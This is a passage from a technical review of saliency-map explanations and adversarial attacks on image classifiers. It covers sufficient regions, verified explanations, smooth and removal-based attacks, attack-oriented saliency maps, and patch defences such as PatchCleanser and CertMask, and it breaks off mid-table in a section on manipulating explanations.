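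*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, from March 2026, compared saliency maps from ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training of a network that also blurs its own feature maps at an early layer. It measured several properties of the maps and collected ratings from 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated plain gradient maps for 20 pictures, ten from CIFAR-10 and ten from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing.

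| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurred feature maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Sparsity of the maps on CIFAR-10 (higher is sparser) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Instability of the maps on CIFAR-10 (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| "Sufficient information", rated 1 to 5 | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
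| "I trust the classification", rated 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as the most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

The instability row measures how much a map changes relative to the change in the network's logits while the label stays the same. Adversarial training increased instability on all three datasets, although the maps became more stable when the researchers added noise to the picture. Participants described the maps from adversarial training as sharper but incomplete. Blurring the feature maps helped most with the incompleteness and hardly changed the trust rating.

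Participants clearly preferred the maps from networks with adversarial training, but they could not tell whether a map was accurate. The result was more modest in a deletion test with ROAD's imputation, where higher scores are better. For plain gradients, adversarial training alone changed the score from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and left it at 0.13 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The trust rating still rose by a full point, so it probably reflects how the maps look more than how accurate they are.

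The clearer maps also describe a different network, the adversarially trained one, so they don't explain the ordinary classifier's decisions. Using the adversarially trained classifier instead would make its maps relevant, but it is less accurate. On ImageNette, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%.

### What makes a region sufficient

The methods for finding sufficient regions fill the rest of the picture with blur, grey or some other content and check that the score stays high. Under a stricter definition, a region is sufficient exactly when no adversarial attack on the rest of the picture can change the label. The attack is limited to a chosen set of changes, such as any legal pixel value or at most $\epsilon$ per pixel.

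Suppose a classifier takes an image of three pixels, each black or white, and outputs "yes" if pixel 1 and at least one of pixels 2 and 3 are white. The input is all white, and any pixel outside the region may turn black.

| Region that stays the same | Change outside it that alters the label | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | Turn pixels 2 and 3 black | No |
| Pixels 2 and 3 | Turn pixel 1 black | No |
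| Pixels 1 and 2 | None | Yes |
| Pixels 1 and 3 | None | Yes |

The minimal sufficient regions are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and the minimal sets of pixels that can alter the label are {1} and {2, 3}. The sufficient regions are the minimal sets that share at least one pixel with every label-changing set, and vice versa, so either list can be worked out from the other. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) credits the general proof, for any single input, to a 2020 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues, and traces the idea to 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems.

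This overlap resembles the earlier one between sufficient and destroying regions, which Kelly and Chockler proved only for classifiers whose label never changes as more of the picture appears. This one doesn't need that assumption, because the stricter definition covers every way of filling in the rest of the picture, including the 20 extra pixels that changed the label from ladybug to newt.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, had earlier proved a related result that doesn't depend on any particular input. They define an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a label wherever it occurs, and a counterexample as a minimal set that rules the label out. Every explanation must contradict every counterexample on at least one feature. Otherwise one could build an input containing both, which would have the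 label and not have it. For the three-pixel classifier:

- The explanations of "yes" are "1 and 2 are white" and "1 and 3 are white".
- The counterexamples are "1 is black" and "2 and 3 are black".

Filling in a counterexample's remaining pixels from a given image produces an adversarial example. If the image is all white, the counterexample "pixel 1 is black" changes one pixel and "pixels 2 and 3 are black" changes two, so the nearest adversarial example is the image with only pixel 1 turned black.

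The link also gives a way to compute explanations with adversarial attacks. The search starts with an empty region, so the attack can change any pixel. If the attack succeeds by changing only pixel 1, the region must include pixel 1. The next attack can change every pixel except pixel 1. If it succeeds by changing pixels 2 and 3, the region must also include at least one of them. The search then tries {1, 2}. If no attack on the remaining pixels succeeds, the search ends with {1, 2} as the explanation, and no smaller region would work.

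Attacks that change few pixels make this search faster. If the first attack had changed all three pixels, it would have shown only that the region needs at least one of them. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) uses batches of sparse attacks to find explanations of text classifiers faster. Proposing a region is also hard, because it requires finding the smallest set that overlaps all the others. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that this problem is NP-hard, although modern solvers can often solve it in practice.

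### Attacks confined to a region

For large networks, one can skip the proof and measure how large a perturbation an attack needs. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh et al., 2021) evaluates a region by the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. This size should be small for perturbations inside the region if the region matters, and large for perturbations outside it if the region is nearly enough by itself to determine the label.

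For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation confined to a set of pixels $S$ has length

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w_S \rVert_2},$$

where $w_S$ contains the weights of those pixels, again ignoring the limits on pixel values. For a region of a given size, both distances therefore favour the pixels with the largest weights, whatever the photograph shows there. This is the gradient map's problem once more.

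Trędowicz and colleagues, who developed SEAMS, ran a test of the first kind. They confined an attack to the 5% of pixels that a saliency method ranked highest, about 2,500 in a 224 by 224 picture, and allowed each value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. Trędowicz and colleagues report how often the label changed on two transformers:

| Method that chose the pixels | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-III |
|---|---|---|
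| SEAMS | 85.2% | 56.5% |
| LeGrad | 90.1% | 65.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 92.6% | 56.5% |
| DAVE | 92.6% | 62.4% |
| Gradient times input | 97.5% | 61.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 98.8% | 71.8% |

Trędowicz and colleagues consider a low success rate good because it suggests that SEAMS selects stable evidence rather than sensitive pixels. By Hsieh and colleagues' first measure, the same result would count against SEAMS, because changing the most important pixels should easily change the label.

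The test's design also partly determines the outcome. The other methods in the table use gradients, which are large where small changes have large effects, and the attack exploits those pixels. The test supports the claim that SEAMS selects different pixels from gradient methods, but without a control that attacks a random 5% of the pixels, it can't show whether the SEAMS pixels are unusually stable or ordinary.

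The differences are also small. Trędowicz and colleagues report a sample of 100 images, but the percentages match whole numbers of images only if the totals were about 81 and 85. If so, SEAMS would lead LeGrad by four images on ViT-B/16.

A test of sufficiency would instead leave the top 5% of pixels unchanged and attack the other 95%. On networks without adversarial training, this attack would probably succeed almost every time, whichever method chose the pixels, so the methods would need to be compared by the size of the smallest successful attack.

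### Verified explanations

When an attack on the rest of the picture fails, a better one might still succeed. A verifier removes this doubt by encoding the network as mathematical constraints, then either finding a change that alters the label or proving that none exists within the allowed limits. Ignatiev and colleagues mention an early example, Reluplex, which works on networks with ReLU activations.

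VeriX, a method by Wu, Wu and Barrett, uses a verifier to build a sufficient region. It goes through the pixels one at a time, usually starting with those to which the network is least sensitive. If the verifier proves that the label can't change even when a pixel and all those already released vary together, VeriX releases that pixel too. Otherwise the pixel stays in the explanation. The final region is minimal in that no pixel can be dropped from it without allowing the label to change, but a different order might have produced a smaller region.

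The guarantee is much stronger than any from a mask search, but it takes far more computation. A 28 by 28 digit needs 784 proofs, and a 224 by 224 photograph would need 50,176, each on a much larger network. VeriX's experiments used small networks for handwritten digits, traffic signs and images from a taxiing aircraft.

EVA, by Fel and colleagues, ranks image regions using bounds on how much the outputs can change when part of the image varies, rather than exact proofs. The bounds cover every allowed change, which sampling methods such as RISE can't do, but they become looser as they pass through more layers. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) describes exact formal explanations of neural networks as a substantial computational challenge, and verifiers as an increasingly common way to approximate them.

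Even with unlimited computing power, the result would depend heavily on the allowed changes. In the earlier linear classifier, 25,500 pixels each add 0.01 to the score and 24,500 each subtract 0.01, for a total of 10. Suppose an attacker can dim every pixel outside the explanation by up to a fraction $\epsilon$. Dimming $n$ positive pixels lowers the score by $0.01\,\epsilon\, n$, so the attacker cannot change the label if fewer than $1{,}000/\epsilon$ positive pixels are outside the explanation.

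| Allowed dimming | Pixels in the smallest guaranteed explanation |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0 |
| 4% | 501 |
| 10% | 15,501 |
| 100% | 24,501 |

At 3%, the explanation is empty because no allowed change alters the label. At 10%, it contains at least 12,501 background pixels, since the object has only 3,000 positive ones. Any 15,501 positive pixels will do, so the order in which the search visits them determines which ones the explanation includes. All of these explanations are provably correct, but none singles out the object, which supplies all the net evidence.

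## Attacks that use smoothness or saliency

Researchers who design attacks also use smoothing, removal and saliency maps, but they want to change the classifier's label rather than explain it. Their results therefore don't always show which part of an image the classifier relies on.

### A smooth change to a sharp picture

SmoothFool adds a smooth pattern to a picture, whereas Fong and Vedaldi smooth the picture itself. These two changes can be nearly opposite. For example, a row of four pixels might have values (0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2), and a blur might replace each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, counting the two end pixels as neighbours. The blur sets every pixel to 0.5, which removes the stripes. The change it makes is (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3), the roughest possible pattern on four pixels. Adding 0.1 to every pixel is a perfectly smooth change, but it leaves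 the stripes as strong as before.

Dabouei and colleagues' roughness penalty, $\lVert \delta - \delta * h \rVert^2$, is 0.36 for the change that removes the stripes and zero for the change that brightens the row, if $h$ is the same blur. Blurring a region with a smooth mask doesn't make the perturbation any smoother in this sense, because the perturbation is $(1 - m) \odot (r - x)$, and $r - x$ contains all the fine detail that the blur removes.

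The linear classifier $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ shows how much smoothness costs an attacker. To bring the output to zero by moving along some direction $v$, the perturbation has to be

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{w^\top v}\,v, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert = \frac{|f(x)|\,\lVert v \rVert}{|w^\top v|}.$$

The length is smallest when $v = w$. SmoothFool uses blurred weights instead, $v = g * w$, where $g$ is a blur that the attacker chooses. With an output of 4 and the blur from the example above:

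| Weights | Blurred weights | Smallest perturbation | Length | Smooth perturbation | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 3, 1) | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (−0.6, −0.2, −0.6, −0.2) | 0.89 | (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 1.00 |
| (3, −1, 3, −1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (−0.6, 0.2, −0.6, 0.2) | 0.89 | (−1, −1, −1, −1) | 2.00 |

In the second row, the smooth perturbation darkens all four pixels, although darkening two of them raises the output. It therefore has to be more than twice as long as the smallest perturbation. With weights of (1, −1, 1, −1), the blurred weights are all zero and no smooth perturbation of this kind exists.

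Dabouei and colleagues call this solution optimal, but that is true only for a suitable blur. Minimising the squared length plus $\lambda$ times the roughness penalty also gives a blurred copy of $w$, but $\lambda$ and $h$ then determine the blur. SmoothFool instead uses a Gaussian blur with its width as a free parameter.

Deep networks aren't linear, so SmoothFool repeats the linear step:

1. Run DeepFool, an attack that finds a nearly minimal perturbation, to get a nearby image with a different label.
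2. At that image, subtract the gradient of the original class from the gradient of the new one. This gives $w$ for the nearest stretch of the boundary between the two classes.
3. Blur $w$ and move the picture along the result, as far as the linear formula requires.
4. If some pixels leave the legal range, reduce the perturbation around them as well. Cutting off each pixel separately would put sharp edges back into the pattern.
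5. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise start again from the new picture.

Dabouei and colleagues increased the width of the blur and recorded how often the attack still succeeded on correctly classified images. They used two networks for each dataset, and the table gives the result for the more resistant one.

| Dataset | Widest blur with 100% success | Widest blur with 20% success |
|---|---|---|
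| MNIST | 4.1 pixels | 7.8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.4 pixels | 124.4 pixels |
| ImageNet | 19.3 pixels | 165.3 pixels |

The widths are standard deviations. On CIFAR-10, half the attacks still worked at 32.8 pixels, about the width of the whole image, where the perturbation is little more than a tint. Some classes are much more sensitive to such tints than others. At a width of 100 pixels, the attack on one network succeeded for 52.1% of birds but only 6.5% of automobiles. Automobiles were the most resistant class for both networks, perhaps because cars come in many colours, which makes colour a poor cue for them.

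Smoothness makes the perturbations larger. Dabouei and colleagues report that, with a blur of 2 pixels, smooth perturbations are 1.8 times larger than DeepFool's. However, they measured increases of 1.5 to 2.3 times on MNIST and ImageNet, and about 8 times on CIFAR-10.

Smoothing is the usual way to protect explanations from adversarial masks, but these results show that smoothness alone doesn't stop an attack. In Sagemüller and Verdier's experiment, the suspicious paths vanished once the filter reached 5 pixels, but on ImageNet SmoothFool still succeeds every time at 19 pixels. Unlike SmoothFool, a mask can only move each pixel towards its replacement, and a smooth mask can't set the direction of the change pixel by pixel.

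### Attacks that remove something

Other attacks change the label by taking detail away, which brings them much closer to the deletion game. Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, replace each pixel $p$ with a weighted average of $N$ others:

$$x'_p = \sum_q k_{pq}\, x_q, \qquad \sum_q k_{pq} = 1$$

The search adjusts the weights $k_{pq}$ to make the classifier's loss as large as possible. If every pixel has its own weights, the result looks like noise rather than blur. The main version of the attack therefore imitates a moving object. A separate program, PoolNet, first outlines the object that stands out in the picture. Its pixels all share one set of weights and one direction of movement, and the background has its own direction.

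Guo and colleagues compared the attack with simpler changes, including Fong and Vedaldi's masks used as attacks. They computed all the optimised changes for Inception-v3 and then tested the same pictures on three other networks.

| Change to the picture | Success on Inception-v3 | Success on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, whole picture | 34.7% | 18.4–26.1% |
| Gaussian blur, object only | 13.6% | 5.2–7.1% |
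| Gaussian blur, background only | 18.8% | 9.2–12.0% |
| Fong and Vedaldi's search, with blur | 34.7% | 0.5–3.6% |
| Fong and Vedaldi's search, with noise | 95.8% | 15.6–22.9% |
| Optimised motion blur | 65.6% | 29.7–33.5% |
| Separate weights for every pixel | 89.2% | 65.5–71.2% |

The masks with blur rarely fooled another network. They may have been partly adversarial, or the other networks may have used evidence that the masks left visible. The 34.7% on Inception-v3 may be too low, because Guo and colleagues gave the iterative attacks ten steps, while Fong and Vedaldi's search takes 300. Noise was far more effective than blur, but it's unclear from these figures how much of the difference comes from removing more content and how much from the contrasts that noise adds.

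Guo and colleagues say that their attack differs from Fong and Vedaldi's method mainly because it learns the blur itself. This also stops the attack from being an explanation, because a fall in the score then depends partly on the network's weaknesses, whereas with a blur fixed in advance it depends mostly on what the region contained. PoolNet also picks the region before the search begins, so the search can't discover which region matters.

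The table's plain Gaussian rows are more informative about what the network uses, because they are in effect an experiment in removing either the object or the background. Blurring only the background changed the label more often than blurring only the object. This suggests that context matters, but the comparison doesn't control for the size of the blurred area, and the object that stands out may not be the labeled one.

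Motion blur also weakens one argument for ignoring artefacts. Fong and Vedaldi excluded them because pictures with artefacts almost never occur in normal use, but cameras often produce motion blur. In a simulator, Guo and colleagues moved a camera along the path the attack had computed for a parked car. The resulting pictures fooled Inception-v3 in 85.3% of cases, but the other networks in less than 15%.

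*AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) removes fine detail with the method that JPEG files use to save space. It cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. Larger steps round more of the weak patterns to zero, which removes them from the picture. The attack adjusts the step sizes until the classifier's label changes.

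Rounding can strengthen patterns as well as remove them, which gives the attack a way to add evidence. With a step of 8, a pattern of strength 3 becomes 0, but one of strength 13 becomes 16. The rounded picture contains less information, in the sense that it takes fewer values, even though some of its patterns are stronger.

Duan and colleagues tested AdvDrop on 2,000 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. Even with the tightest limit on the steps, it changed the label in 98.6% of cases, and when the attacker chose a particular wrong label, it produced that label in 97.2%. Removing the evidence for a penguin shouldn't normally make the network classify the photograph as whichever of 999 other classes the attacker names. AdvDrop mostly removes high frequencies, the finest detail, but when Duan and colleagues removed the high frequencies altogether, the network still classified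 86.5% of the photographs correctly. The attack's success must therefore depend mainly on which details it alters, much as the effect of the faint mask in the earlier linear example depended on which pixels it dimmed.

Duan and colleagues also checked whether AdvDrop removes detail from the regions that most influence the network's output, by comparing the attack's changes with Grad-CAM maps for a few images. For a cardoon, a kind of thistle, Grad-CAM marked the flower, and the attack altered both the flower and the part below it. For a penguin, Grad-CAM marked the head, but the attack mostly altered the richly textured body. The attack has no penalty on the size of the area it changes, so its changes need not be confined to a small region.

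An attack by removal can serve as a deletion explanation if its effect comes from what the region contained, not from how the attack removed it. A simple test is to blur the penguin's body with an ordinary Gaussian and see whether the "penguin" score falls. If it does, the network uses evidence in that region. Otherwise, the altered body shows only where the network was easy to fool. Some attacks fail this condition by design. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022), for example, removes details of the original class but also adds details from a picture of the target class.

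Smooth perturbations and dropped detail also tend to get past defences designed to filter out noise.

### Saliency maps made for attackers

"Saliency" has three meanings in this research. In PoolNet, it means what stands out to a person, while in explanations it means what affects the classifier's score. In attack research, *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) describes a saliency map as a rule for combining gradients to serve the attacker's goal.

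The attackers' version comes from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, who adapted what had been a visualisation tool. Suppose an attacker wants the network to see class $t$ and may only brighten pixels. A useful pixel raises the output for $t$ and lowers the total for all the other classes:

$$S(x, t)_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j \ne t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

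The map is zero wherever brightening the pixel would lower $F_t$ or raise the total for the others. If $F$ were the softmax scores, which add up to 1, the sum would always be the negative of the first factor, and the map would be the ordinary gradient with its negative entries set to zero and the rest squared. Papernot and colleagues use the logits, so brightening a pixel can move $F_t$ and the total for the others in the same direction.

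Brightening a single pixel rarely raises the target class's output while lowering the combined output of the other classes, so the attack searches for pairs of pixels. In the paper's example, one pixel has derivatives of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes combined, and another has −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but the pair does, with summed derivatives of 4.5 and −5.9. The attack turns the best pair fully white, recomputes the saliency map and repeats.

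Papernot and colleagues tried to turn 30,000 handwritten digits into each of the nine other digits. They succeeded in 97.1% of cases, changing 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls the method very slow. Papernot and colleagues needed less than a second per digit, but the number of pairs of pixels the method considers grows with the square of the number of pixels, from about 307,000 for a digit to 1.26 billion for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

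A second version turns pixels black instead. MNIST digits are light strokes on a black background, so this literally removes parts of the digit by replacing them with the background colour. It succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels leaves the network with less information for classification. Turning a 1 into an 8 is also harder by erasing than by drawing.

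Starting from an entirely black image, the brightening attack drew patterns that the network classified as digits, and a person could recognise the 0, 2, 3 and 5. The maps evidently carry information about what the network has learned, but this result, like the tests of FGVis on black images, also shows how easily such a search can create evidence that was not in the image.

The altered digits have visible specks, so Papernot and colleagues asked 349 people what digits they saw. Participants correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits and about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed. When more pixels were changed, they correctly named 71%.

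### Confining an attack to a region

Later methods take a saliency map made for explanation and attack only where it is bright. *CAMERAS* (2021) does this with a penalty. If $\Psi$ is the map, the search minimises

$$J(x + \delta) + 50\,\lVert \delta \odot (1 - \Psi) \rVert_2,$$

where $J$ is the loss for the class the network considered least likely. Changes in the brightest regions are nearly free, and changes elsewhere are expensive.

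*DDSA* (Hu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses integrated gradients to select which pixels an attack may change. On CIFAR-10, cutting the permitted area from 100% to 40% of the image lowered the success rate of the single-step gradient-sign attack from 84.4% to 76.1%. The success rate of a 60-step attack fell only from 99.9% to 98.6%. Hu and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients identify the influential pixels. They show that changing the selected pixels raises the classifier's loss more than changing random ones, but they give no success rates for random pixels. The 60-step attack is so strong that it might have succeeded nearly as often with any 40% of the pixels.

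For a linear classifier whose weights follow a normal distribution, changing only the 40% of pixels with the largest absolute weights achieves 70% of the gradient-sign attack's full effect, compared with 40% for a random choice. The plain gradient is therefore the best guide for choosing pixels in this attack. Integrated gradients ranks pixels by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which makes a better explanation but is less effective for choosing pixels to attack.

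This is a reason to be wary of *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024), which treats a higher success rate for such attacks as a sign that the map explains the model better. Trędowicz and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a similar test. Neither conclusion is reliable, because such tests measure sensitivity to small changes, not the importance of what the pixels currently show.

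*Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein, 2026) uses estimated Shapley values instead of gradients. Mollard and colleagues observe that pixels of medium brightness usually have values near zero, so moving a supporting pixel towards medium brightness should neutralise it. They argue that this isn't enough to change the label, because neighbouring pixels are correlated and the neutralised area leaves a gap with the same shape. ROAR has the same problem when the outline of a removed region reveals the label. Mollard and colleagues therefore propose also pushing the pixels that count against the class towards black or white.

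Their printed formula instead darkens every influential bright pixel and brightens every influential dark one, whether the pixel supports the class or opposes it. If the experiments used that formula, neutralising pixels worked fairly well by itself. The attack changed the label more often than a repeated gradient-sign attack on three of four datasets (e.g. 73% against 52% for animal faces) and less often on pictures of cats and dogs (89% against 98%). The comparison is rough, though, because Mollard and colleagues set the strength of both attacks by eye so that the changes were barely visible.

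Other attacks avoid the important region because people look at it. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) allows only tiny changes in the foreground and larger ones in the background. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) also preserves the main subject, and measures how much of the classifier's gradient falls on the subject and how much on the rest of the picture. *IAP* (2025) decides where to place a patch by combining a Grad-CAM map of what matters to the classifier with a map of where people would notice a change.

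The position of a successful attack is weak evidence about what the classifier normally uses. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) cites earlier work in which a small visible pattern misled networks even when it was nowhere near the main object. The network responded to the pattern itself, and may not have used that part of the image before the pattern was added.

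This also applies to attacks that find their own region by changing as few pixels as possible. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) changes a few groups of adjacent pixels and presents them as the regions critical to the network. They are critical in that changing them is enough to alter the label, but this doesn't show whether their original content mattered. Blurring them would help to answer that.

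Two papers from November 2026 show how similar these searches have become to the ones used for explanation. *RLGPA* (2026) starts from a successful attack and looks for changed pixels it can restore while the classifier still gives the wrong label. Zhou and colleagues removed segments in a similar way, but kept the right label for as long as possible. Both results depend on the order of the search, and *RLGPA* uses reinforcement learning to decide how many pixels to restore at a time.

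*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes every attack that changes a limited number of pixels as a search over which pixels to change and what values to give them. It proves that when a pixel changes by its full range, the gradient's prediction of the effect can be wrong by an amount that depends on the local curvature. Its attack therefore uses the gradient only to choose a candidate change, then runs the network to check whether the change helps. Gradient saliency maps have the same kind of problem when scores saturate.

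The table compares the deletion game with the main kinds of attack.

| | Deletion explanation | Smooth perturbation | Attack by removal | Attack on few pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Lower one class's score | Change the label | Change the label | Change the label, often to a chosen one |
| Permitted change | From the original towards a fixed replacement | Brighter or darker, with neighbouring pixels changing alike | Averaging nearby pixels, or coarser rounding of detail | Any legal value at the selected pixels |
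| Measure of size | Area removed | Length and roughness of the perturbation | Extent of the blur, or size of the rounding steps | Number of pixels changed |
| Visibility | A person should see what has gone | At most a soft tint or shadow | Looks like ordinary blur, or like the original | Specks may show, but a person still gives the original label |
| Test of success | The score also falls when something else replaces the region | The label changes although the pattern is smooth | The label changes although the picture looks natural | The label changes within the pixel limit |

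## Explanations when someone is attacking the classifier

A mask computed on an attacked picture explains the wrong label, so it might reveal that someone has tampered with the picture, and perhaps where. But an attacker who knows about the mask can try to control it along with the label.

### Detecting and undoing an attack with a mask

Fong and Vedaldi ran their mask search on photographs they had attacked with what they call the "one-step iterative method", which changed each pixel value by at most 8. It is unclear from the name whether the attack took one step or many. The masks looked abnormal. To measure this, they trained an AlexNet on 4,000 examples to distinguish the masks of attacked photographs from those of clean ones. It was right on 93.6% of 1,000 other examples, far more often than with maps from the other methods they tried.

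Fong and Vedaldi also applied the masks to the attacked pictures. In 5,000 cases, the network's original label was its first choice again 40.64% of the time, and the true label was its first choice 37.32% of the time. The original label was always among the top five, but they don't report how often it was there before masking.

The masks may be only partly responsible for this result, because blurring alone weakens fine noise. If an attack moved each pixel independently up or down by 8 steps, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels would shrink the typical change by a factor of about $2\sigma\sqrt{\pi}$. A blur of only 1 pixel would reduce the change to about 2.3 steps, while stripes 20 pixels apart would keep 95% of their contrast. Lightly blurring the whole picture would therefore have been a useful control.

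Fong and Vedaldi tested their detector only on a standard attack. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested a simpler detector, feature squeezing, against an attack designed to evade it. Feature squeezing compares the network's predictions before and after a change such as smoothing. With a 3 by 3 smoothing filter, it caught 97.3% of ordinary attacks on a ResNet-50. When Zhang and colleagues added a term to the attack that kept the two predictions similar, detection fell to 16.5% or 3.4%, depending on which explanation method the attack was also designed to fool. They did not retest Fong and Vedaldi's detector, but the result is a strong reason not to rely on it against an attacker who knows about it.

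Researchers also disagree about whether attacks show up in other kinds of map. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a VGG16 in three ways, and the maps of clean and attacked pictures looked the same with every method except their own. Zhang and colleagues found ordinary attacks easy to spot with all four methods they tried. Zhang's attack ran for up to 1,000 steps and pushed the wrong label's score to about 1, which may have changed the maps more than Gu and Tresp's attacks did. To show what favours one class over another, Gu and Tresp's method subtracts the second class's guided backpropagation map from the first's. They acknowledge that it assumes the attacker doesn't know about it.

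### Finding the attacked region

When an attack is confined to one region, researchers know what caused the label, which they rarely do otherwise. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) used this to test three explanation methods in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*. They divided 112 of their own photographs into segments and attacked up to ten segments of each, one at a time, until an Inception-v3 network classified the picture as a wolf spider. This gave 608 attacked pictures. They then measured how well each method's highest-ranked pixels overlapped with the attacked segment.

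All three methods did clearly better than chance. LIME had the best average rank, at 1.36 out of 3, followed by guided backpropagation at 2.06 and the plain gradient at 2.58. The gradient came last even though the attack itself follows the gradient. LIME selects whole superpixels, and the attacked regions were also solid segments, so a speckled map was at a disadvantage even if its brightest pixels were in the right place. Göpfert and colleagues did not test optimised masks. They point out that the rest of the picture can contribute to the wrong label, so a method that marks pixels outside the attacked segment isn't necessarily mistaken.

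### Covering adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a small area that the attacker can fill with anything, such as a printed sticker. If the defender could find the patch, covering it would remove the attack. An early defence, local gradients smoothing, looks for areas where brightness changes sharply between neighbouring pixels. It then computes

$$T(x) = x \odot (1 - \lambda\, g(x)),$$

where $g$ measures the sharpness of those changes and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Despite the name, this formula darkens the sharp areas rather than averaging them. It also damages ordinary texture, so Cheng and Wang, in *Enhanced Local Gradient Smoothing* (2022), restrict it to areas that a saliency map marks as well. They report higher accuracy, but they always placed the patch near the top right corner, and they did not design it to evade the defence. An attacker who knew about the defence could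 make the patch smoother or try to keep the saliency map away from it.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, avoid having to find the patch. They cover the picture with every mask from a set chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole patch, wherever it is. For a patch $p$ pixels wide and masks placed $s$ pixels apart, each mask must be at least $p + s - 1$ pixels wide. A patch filling 2% of a 224 by 224 picture is about 32 pixels wide. With six positions in each direction, the spacing is 33 pixels, and the defence needs 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide. It works as follows:

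1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the results. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority. Keep it in place and add every mask in the set as a second one.
3. If all the labels with two masks agree with the label from the first mask, return that label.
4. If no label passes this test, return the majority label from step 1.

If the classifier labels the clean picture "dog" under every possible pair of masks, no patch of the permitted size can change the final answer. One of the masks hides the patch completely, so under that mask the attacked picture is identical to the clean one and gets the label "dog". This means the labels in step 1 can't all be wrong. A wrong label can't pass step 3, because one of the second masks hides the patch and gives "dog". If most labels in step 1 are wrong, the mask that hides the patch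 is in the minority, and its label passes step 3 because every second mask gives "dog".

On ImageNet, this defence labelled 83.9% of unaltered pictures correctly, and Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% against any square patch covering 2% of the picture. The second figure is a lower bound on accuracy under such attacks, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. Certifying a picture requires the clean version and its correct label, so the bound applies to a labelled test set. *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify pictures that may already contain a patch, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give a picture several labels.

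The certificate is closely related to the deletion game. A picture fails certification if hiding two squares changes its label, which is likely when the object is small or the evidence is concentrated in one place. It can also fail because the classifier handles covered pictures badly, the same missingness bias that can ruin an explanation. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), the original defence certified only 1.7% of traffic signs on one network and 4.8% on another. Training on masked pictures raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%.

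*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 75.5%, against PatchCleanser's 62.1%, using one round of masks. Every possible patch position is hidden by six of the masks. If the labels disagree and some label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label. The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that the vote gives the right answer. By the paper's formula, the 2% setting needs 1,176 masks. If the classifier correctly answers "dog" for the six masks that hide the patch, but also answers "dog" for one other mask and "cat" for the remaining 1,169, then "dog" appears seven times and the defence returns "cat". The seventh "dog" could easily come from a mask that hides all but the edge of the patch. The 75.5% is therefore not guaranteed in the way that PatchCleanser's 62.1% is.

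### Changing the map without changing the label

An attacker may want to change only the explanation, without changing the label. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) recount in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* that Ghorbani and colleagues showed small perturbations can do this to several gradient-based methods.

This is possible because the score and its gradient are different functions of the picture. A small change $\delta$ moves the score by about $\nabla f^\top \delta$ and the gradient map by about $H\delta$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives. The attacker looks for a $\delta$ that makes the first small and the second large, and with 150,528 colour values there are plenty of directions to choose from. A classifier with two pixels is enough to show the effect. Let its score be $\max(x_1, x_2)$:

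| Picture | Score | Gradient map | Drop when each pixel turns black |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.50) | 0.51 | (1, 0) | (0.01, 0) |
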